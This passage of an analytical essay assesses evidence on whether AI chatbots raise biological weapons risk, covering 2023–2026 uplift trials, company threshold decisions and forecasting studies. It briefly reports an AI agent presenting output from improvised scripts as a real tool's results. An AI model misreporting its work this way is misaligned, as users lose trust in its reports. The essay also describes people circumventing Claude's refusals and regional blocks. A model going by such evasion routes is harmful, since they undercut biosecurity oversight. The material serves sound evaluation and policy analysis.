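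| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 36 in the main comparison | Internet with and without a chatbot | Frequent from one chatbot | 0.22 points lower out of 9 with a chatbot; not significant |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet with and without GPT-4 | Some for students, few for experts | 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) points higher out of 10; not significant after correction |

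### What a null result can rule out

Researchers call a result null when they find no statistically significant difference. A null result doesn't prove there is no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect its study could have missed. Dividing the gap of 0.22 points by its t-value of 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45, and with twelve teams the 95 per cent range extends about 2.2 standard errors either way. The data are therefore consistent with a chatbot making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues similarly report that their study could detect a change of about one point, and would have needed roughly ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22.

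Even the top of this range would raise the average plan from the internet-only teams' 3.52 to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale means a plan with multiple flaws. If the public chatbots of 2023 had turned ordinary researchers into competent attackers, the scores would have shown it. RAND could not exclude a modest improvement, or a large one for a few unusual people.

The second possibility is harder to test. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 could complete some dangerous task with the internet, and 1 in 100 could do it with a chatbot. That tenfold uplift would matter a great deal if millions of people had the chatbot. But in a study with 25 people in each group, there is about a three in four chance that nobody in either group would succeed, and the researchers would see no difference. Marking out of 10 helps because it gives credit for partial progress. However, OpenAI's accuracy marks gave no credit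 for later steps to anyone who missed an early one. Walsh (2024) pointed out that someone who got nearly everything right could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their sample could detect only very large effects, and wrote that in this field a false negative may do far more harm than a false positive. Standard statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false positives. A drug company has to show that its drug works, and if the trial is too small, patients go without a drug that might have helped. If a safety team sets up its test the same way, a trial that is too small makes the model look safe.

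Neither study tested physical work. Mouton and colleagues scored plans, and OpenAI scored written answers. A later trial tested 153 people in a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily people found dangerous protocols online without AI. They reasoned that because bioterrorism is still rare, something else must be holding attackers back, such as laboratory access or skill. The easy access to information online also helps explain the small uplift, since a chatbot can add little when the internet-only group already finds most of the information.

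Comparing AI to whatever people already have can also hide a growing risk. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds only slightly to the risk from existing technology but the additions accumulate. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to what the last one allowed, no single comparison looks alarming, yet the total rises about 2.6-fold. OpenAI avoided this by disqualifying anyone in the internet-only group who used generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines. Later studies that let their control groups use the internet as it now is would instead measure what a model adds to an internet that already includes AI.

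### The verdicts of 2024

By the spring of 2024, some commentators considered the matter settled. In April, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. The foundation argued that experts had said chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" but had changed their assessment after closer study. It described this as an "about-face" by scientists and technology companies, and drew from it a lesson about the dangers of premature regulation.

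ITIF was right about a good deal. It opposed banning open-source models, and in 2023 there was almost no controlled evidence to support a ban based on what existing models could do. It also favoured biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. On that point it was closer to the people it criticised than it acknowledged, since Soice and colleagues had already recommended screening all synthetic DNA orders. Gopal and colleagues had not asked for a ban either. They wanted developers who release model files to carry catastrophe insurance, with premiums that rise with the model's tested abilities, so a harmless model would cost little to insure.

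The weak part of ITIF's argument is the time frame. It quoted Amodei's testimony that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to mount a biological attack "in the next few years", but countered it with tests of models from 2023. His forecast was for two to three years, and nine months had passed. ITIF also quoted a US commission on biotechnology as finding that chatbots do not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. A review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, discussed below, quotes more of the commission's sentence, which begins "At this time" and so limits the finding to the present.

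ITIF also claimed that RAND had essentially reversed the tone of its earlier assessment, and the claim has some merit. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND's October announcement of its preliminary study, suggested that attacks which once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed if attackers used AI. But the preliminary report, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023), found only that AI could produce concerning text, and left the practical effect to future research. When the same researchers reported on that effect three months later, they changed their emphasis but did not reverse an earlier finding.

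RAND encouraged some of the misreading by announcing in its press release that the current generation of models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the findings of a study that looked only at planning. In the more careful report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Planning an attack might be just beyond the chatbots' abilities, or it might stay out of reach. OpenAI likewise wrote that future systems could possibly give malicious actors sizable benefits.

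At the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published the fullest review of the evidence, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), and judged that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". They noted that Soice and colleagues had not compared chatbots with the internet, that one firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in all three studies that did, and that getting information is only an early step towards an attack. In March, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had similarly found that, for most kinds of misuse, past studies had not clearly assessed what open models added to existing tools such as web search.

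Peppin and colleagues somewhat overstated how consistent their evidence was. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, but their own summary lists the significance of Anthropic's result for Claude 3, a "minor uplift", as unclear, and RAND's chatbot teams had done slightly worse than the others. Several of the thirteen authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in light regulation, much as Anthropic's critics suspected it of having an interest in raising alarm. But they limited their conclusion to current models and acknowledged that the earlier researchers had not ruled out danger from later ones.

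The sceptics had better evidence on whether the chatbots of 2023 already gave novices dangerous help. The exercises behind the warnings could not have shown that they did, and the controlled studies that could have shown a large effect did not find one. A smaller effect remained possible and even likely, especially for experts using a model that never refused.

The verdict did not hold for later models. By 2026 researchers had reported the trial in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer tasks. RAND itself published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* on the last day of 2025, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun treating new models as possibly dangerous. Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that weapon-making depends on know-how that people can't put into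 words. Their evidence included historical cases, such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that these models could guide users through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. RAND's press release of two years earlier described an older generation of AI, so it does not contradict their title.

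## The 2025 decisions to treat models as near the biological threshold

In January 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild uplift in planning a biological threat. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. By early August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a model with extra protections against biological misuse, although none had shown that its model could do what the 2023 warnings described.

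### Close to the line

OpenAI gave the first notice in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report it published on 25 February with deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological threats, meaning that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A model would reach High, the next level, once it could meaningfully help novices create one. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of this, and that it expected them to reach High "in the near future".

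The test results were mixed. OpenAI gave a version of deep research without safety training 350 multiple-choice questions, written by SecureBio, about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It scored 62 per cent, against a human average of 40. But when OpenAI planted errors in published laboratory protocols and asked for a fix in the model's own words, deep research scored at most 28 per cent, against 42 for the median PhD scientist. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored slightly above the human average on the multiple-choice questions, so a model could evidently beat people on that kind of test well before its developer thought it was near the threshold.

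The Virology Capabilities Test, a harder version of the same idea, made headlines in April. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC created it, according to OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), a 22 April entry in its log of AI incidents and hazards. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the questions, and tried to pick problems that a web search wouldn't solve.

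OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8 per cent right on the virology test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. The model beat 94 per cent of the virologists on those same questions. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, then ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on the questions without images. The best score more than quadrupled over that period. Justen had also worked on the original test, so this was not an independent check, but it does show how fast the models had improved.

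The result weakened the sceptics' argument that chatbots lack the know-how people gain at the bench, since the questions were meant to draw on that know-how. Still, a virologist who scores 22 per cent can go into a laboratory and grow a virus, which o3 can't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the test as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test also didn't measure uplift, since it compared a model with experts. And o3 got more than half the questions wrong, which is a serious problem for a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong.

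### Three companies add protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. The threshold in its policy is the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (roughly, an undergraduate science degree) in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the protections described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), separate AI models monitored conversations with Opus 4 and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and the company tightened security around the model's files to make them harder to steal.

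By Anthropic's account, Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stood in for weapons work, including some about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also told the company that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, but acknowledged that it had not established the need either. It wrote in its announcement that it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold.

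However, Anthropic had decided on the protections before it saw these results. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks, and after that launch the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model, whether or not they proved necessary, so that it would be ready and get some practice.

Anthropic published more of the evidence in September, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company had given people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures.

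Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's null result and pointed out that models had become much better since 2023. That improvement probably explains most of the gap between the two studies, but RAND tested its chatbots with their safeguards on, so refusals may explain some of it.

In laboratory work, by contrast, Anthropic saw no sign of uplift in a 2024 pilot. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on know-how may be less of a barrier than people think. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too simple, to provide strong evidence.

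OpenAI followed on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and act on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. It had said in June that it expected its coming models to reach that level, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI's threshold was whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

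OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already on the verge of crossing the threshold and that each new one was a little better than the last, so small improvements could together push a model past it even if no single one looked important. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a gradual increase in capability, but it also means that no particular test result settled the decision.

The individual results were rather unremarkable. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's multiple-choice virology questions, and it still trailed the experts at repairing protocols. Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and on average they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory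 experience and judgement. They worried about a resourceful, persistent novice, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Much of this evidence is about people with training, although the High threshold concerns novices.

Fortune (2025) dropped the caveat and reported that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit, was closer to OpenAI's wording. It described a risk that the agent could give such help and said the company was taking precautions.

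Google's decision, on 1 August, was the most tentative. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the relevant level if it can significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to give itself time to react. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold, but that further study was needed to decide whether it had reached the critical level. Google added safeguards in the meantime. It found uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", and noted that anyone attempting to cause such harm would need restricted materials and specialised skills and would often fail.

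### What "could not rule it out" is worth

Suppose a company initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that its new model is past the threshold. If the model is past it, the company will fail to rule that out, say, 95 times in 100. If the model is only close, the company might still fail 60 times in 100, because its tests are crude. Failing to rule it out should raise the company's estimate from 20 per cent to about 28.

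Now suppose that the company runs a demanding trial, and novices succeed at something difficult with the model's help. If this would happen 60 times in 100 with a model past the threshold and 5 times in 100 with one that isn't, a positive result raises the probability that the model is past the threshold from the same 20 per cent to 75 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why "could not rule it out" and "shown to be able" are very different statements, even though they may lead a company to install the same safeguards.

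Most of the tests in 2025 were of the first kind. Google explained that its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that fails them is therefore probably safe. As models improve and pass more of these tests, developers lose their grounds for ruling out severe harm, but the passes don't show that the models could cause it. As early as February, OpenAI wrote that one of its biological tests was close to saturation.

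Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because the company had already decided to protect its next top model regardless of its test results. If Opus 4 had scored somewhat lower, Anthropic would presumably have activated the same protections on the same day. The planning trial and the testers' reports are better evidence for judging the 2023 warnings, and the activation deserves little weight.

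Companies don't usually adopt precautions like these voluntarily, because filters use computing power and block legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85 per cent because they were catching too many harmless requests, though it kept blocking requests about virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the companies had thought the danger remote, they would have had good commercial reasons to wait. Still, in September 2025 Anthropic put AI-assisted bioweapons among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

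### From "treat as" to "judge that"

Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026, and the company now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged the model to be short of CB-2, though much less clearly than it had for earlier models. On the first level it was still unsure. The company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, according to a newsletter account, *Behold Mythos!*

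On 1 September, Anthropic changed its wording for the updated Mythos 5.1, writing, "We judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It again placed the model short of CB-2 and attached "some uncertainty" to the whole assessment. This is a finding about the model's abilities rather than a policy of treating it as dangerous, and it goes further than anything the three companies concluded in 2025.

This treatment doesn't apply to every new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from the same June, would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons. For the strongest models, the company has mainly responded by controlling who gets them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research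 can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Counting from July 2023

The two-to-three-year window in Amodei's written testimony ran from the 24th month after the hearing of 25 July 2023 to the 36th.

| Date | Months since the testimony | Model | Developer's conclusion about people without specialist training |
|---|---|---|---|
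| 25 February 2025 | 19 | OpenAI deep research | Not yet High, but "on the cusp" |
| 22 May 2025 | Just under 22 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out |
| 17 July 2025 | Just under 24 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Just over 24 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early alert reached, more study needed |
| June 2026 | About 35 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help |
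| 1 September 2026 | Just over 37 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged able to help, with some uncertainty |

The dates fit the forecast closely. Anthropic and OpenAI took their precautions shortly before the forecast window opened, and Google took its precautions a week after it opened. Anthropic made its firmer judgement five weeks after the window closed. Amodei's looser spoken forecast, "2025, 2026", covers every decision from May 2025 onwards.

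But the thresholds set a lower bar than the forecast. Amodei spoke of AI filling in all the missing pieces, while the thresholds require only significant or meaningful help. If making some weapon involved ten steps that nobody can learn from books, a model that could teach eight of them would probably count as significant help, but an attacker who couldn't manage the other two would still have no weapon. So even a model firmly past CB-1 might not yet do what Amodei described.

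Anthropic gave the warning, wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result, which could have biased its judgment even if everyone involved was honest. People who expect a danger in 2025 will build tests for it and tend to read an ambiguous result that year as confirmation. They may also want the warning they gave the Senate to have been right. But a company trying to vindicate its chief executive could have claimed much more in May 2025 than that it was undecided about whether its model had reached the threshold. OpenAI and Google, which had not made the forecast and compete with Anthropic for customers, reached similar conclusions about their own models.

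The thresholds have changed, too. In August 2026 OpenAI fairly pointed out that it had published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near these levels. But in February 2025 its rules allowed it to release only models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and by July a High rating described a model's underlying ability and called for safeguards. Google had issued three versions of its framework by the time of the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a new class of lower levels to the latest version (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Companies learn as they test and should be free to rewrite their rules, but "past the threshold" in 2026 doesn't mean exactly what it would have meant in 2023.

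### What outsiders found

SecureBio ran the fullest outside assessment that any of the companies published in 2025. Eight of its staff tested a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that depended on gathering many sources. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged one and a half.

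Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing ones that o3 tends to fail biases the comparison against o3. That bias can't explain the whole result, though, because the agent failed just as o3 had on 15 virology questions chosen in much the same way. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours probing the agent reported that it found obscure publications more reliably and could handle long, multi-part requests in one go. It also made things up. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

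OpenAI also hired experts from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, to see whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found that it summarised the literature well, but they saw no significant uplift in designing anything new, feasible and dangerous. Both groups described a faster and better research assistant, and neither reported that a novice could now make a weapon. Their findings fit OpenAI's cautious wording but not the stronger wording in the press.

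These outsiders were less independent than they look. They used access that OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI published their findings. All three companies also relied on SecureBio. OpenAI and Google used its virology questions, while Anthropic charted Claude's progress on the Virology Capabilities Test and consulted SecureBio about how an attack might unfold. SecureBio researchers had also helped run the 2023 classroom and hackathon exercises that did much to spread the early warnings. The organisation has expertise that few others have, and nothing suggests that it got the tests wrong. But if its questions overstate how much laboratory knowledge a model can pass on, that error affected all three companies' assessments, so their three decisions in about ten weeks don't amount to three separate confirmations.

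Some evidence comes from further outside the companies, including Brent and McKelvey's tests at RAND. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It found that 70 per cent thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. This is opinion, and the figure combines people who think the danger is here with people who think it is coming. It is also a little disconcerting that experts in September 2026 were using the same two to three years that Amodei used in July 2023.

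### Five cases from Claude's users

Tests show how a model might help an attacker, but not whether anyone has tried to use it that way. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

The first two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concern gain-of-function research, which means altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to do such work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's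 developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company estimated had provided mainly clerical help.

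The filters did much less in the other cases. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system, which took about an hour. The application was about weakening a virus, so the filters let it through. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing medicines. The filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

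Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and writes: "We do not assert that they intended harm." But it knows that they got around its regional restrictions, that several had state support, and that one asked Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. Each of these facts could be innocent. A scientist in a blocked country can't use Claude without evading the block, and researchers conceal unpublished work for many reasons. However, a scientist's honest intentions don't settle what a programme is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

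Outsiders can't take the question much further because Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or particular agents involved. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The headline on Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* states as fact what the company had left open. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) is more careful and includes the company's statement about intent. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions it is worried about, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

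All five were professionals, some backed by laboratories and government money, while the 2023 warnings had mostly been about people who had neither. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to worrying states want American models and will go to some trouble to get them, not as a sign that attacks with Claude's help were imminent.

Anthropic's judgement about sophisticated users has changed more recently than its judgement about novices. In tests, the 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "clearly" well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic writes that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, the models that prompted the change.

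## Two forecasting studies that erred in opposite directions

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could no longer rule out that their strongest models would help novices make weapons, largely because the models had begun to beat experts on biology tests. Nobody had yet shown whether models that do well on such tests are much help to beginners in a laboratory. Two panels of forecasters made predictions relevant to this question, and both were wrong. Most people on one panel thought AI would match a top team of virologists on a difficult test only after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. The other panel expected AI to more than double the share of novices who could finish a set of laboratory tasks, but novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it.

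### A score that came years early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate predictions, in this case from tournaments on world politics. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

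The institute asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, and most respondents didn't expect it before 2030. o3 later beat 94 per cent of individual specialists on the test, but a team is harder to beat because its members can pool what they know. When the institute worked with SecureBio to measure how well virologists do in teams, it found that o3 already matched a top-performing team. AI had probably also reached another listed capability, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

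The specialists' forecast, made only a few months earlier, was off by about five years or more. They underestimated what AI could do, whereas critics of the 2023 warnings often suspected specialists of exaggerating it. Perhaps they assumed that an AI would need something like the years they had spent learning to solve such problems at the bench. They may also have missed how quickly the models' scores were rising.

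### What a conditional forecast commits people to

The institute also asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, which rose to 1.5 per cent if they assumed that AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026. Several of the other twelve capabilities on the institute's list raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

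The 1.5 per cent figure is a conditional forecast, the probability of one thing assuming another happens. It doesn't apply if the condition fails, just as a warning about companies leaving out safeguards doesn't apply if they include them.

A forecaster's conditional and overall estimates must be consistent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matches the virologists by early 2026, can give that condition at most a 20 per cent chance, because 0.2 × 1.5 equals 0.3. If they give it a 5 per cent chance, they must put the risk at about 0.24 per cent if AI doesn't match the virologists, because 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.24 is roughly 0.3. Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but the experts' numbers are consistent with a group that thought the condition unlikely to be met so soon.

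AI matched top virologists' score almost a year before the date in the question. An expert who imagined this happening by early 2026 probably also imagined AI improving faster than expected at everything else, including coaching people through experiments. The median expert's estimate of 1.5 per cent would then partly reflect those other improvements. If AI reaches the score without the expected improvement in coaching, 1.5 per cent is too high.

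Another of the institute's results suggests that the experts read a great deal into the test. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent, slightly lower than their estimate for a test score. Yet half of all non-experts being able to make flu sounds far more dangerous than a chatbot answering virology questions well. The explanation is probably partly that the experts took the score to imply an ability of that sort, and partly that people can't make such fine distinctions among very small probabilities.

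The experts also thought precautions would work. In the influenza scenario, their median forecast fell from 1.25 per cent back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies defended their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Amodei had made a similar exception for guardrails in his written testimony, without numbers.

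The harm part of this forecast can't be checked properly. The lower estimate implies a 99.7% chance that 2028 passes without a man-made epidemic and the higher one 98.5%, so a year without one would be little help in choosing between them. The capability part had a date and a clear test, so the institute could show within months that this part was wrong.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

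Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI's abilities in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial of this question so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 had the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals should have mattered much less than they did in RAND's 2023 study.

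Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with low-risk materials and produced a virus that can't replicate by itself. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no method, and participants had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the main question was how many people would finish all three.

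Five people in the internet group did (6.6 per cent), against four in the AI group (5.2 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
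| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI grew cells successfully, against 63 per cent of those without (p = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several tasks, and because excluding people who left early can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

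Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. So AI seems to have helped people start and make progress without helping more of them finish.

The people who finished every task were probably unusual. Participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting the virus task, so finishing everything meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If those two successes had been unrelated, about 2 per cent of the internet group and 3 per cent of the AI group would have managed both. The actual share was roughly three times as high in the internet group and twice as high in the AI group. A few able or determined people apparently did well at everything, with or without AI, much as the quality of RAND's attack plans depended on who was in the team.

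Some features of the trial should make readers trust it more than most. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers loosened the criterion for success at virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A null result suits AI companies, but the blinding would have made it hard for a funder to steer the trial towards one, and Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design.

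### How much the trial could have missed

Four successes in the AI group and five in the internet group are too few for a precise estimate. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, and if two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have led by 7.8 per cent to 6.6. Hong and colleagues put the AI group's success rate at 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result on its own is consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

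The researchers had expected much higher success rates. They assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. With the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

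They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that results on one task could inform the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It still seems the best single estimate available, and it suggests that AI helped modestly, if at all.

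Hong and colleagues' trial bears on Anthropic's May 2025 decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, because participants could use that model. If "significant" help to novices meant tripling their success on a typical task, the trial's whole range of estimates would fall below the bar, and a company could have ruled out the danger for that summer's models, but it couldn't have done so if the bar were a doubling. Either way, the result came much too late for Anthropic's decision. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way.

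### The forecasters' second miss

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group.

The first of those numbers was a reasonable guess, since five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate as high as 15 per cent. The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. At 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. The true rate for novices with those models was very unlikely to be above 13 per cent.

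But the trial contradicts the forecasters' view of AI's relative effect less than it contradicts their forecast of the success rate. A rise from 12 to 27 per cent is a 2.25-fold increase, which both of Hong and colleagues' ranges include. The trial shows that the tasks were much harder for novices than people had thought, and it makes a doubling from AI look unlikely without excluding it.

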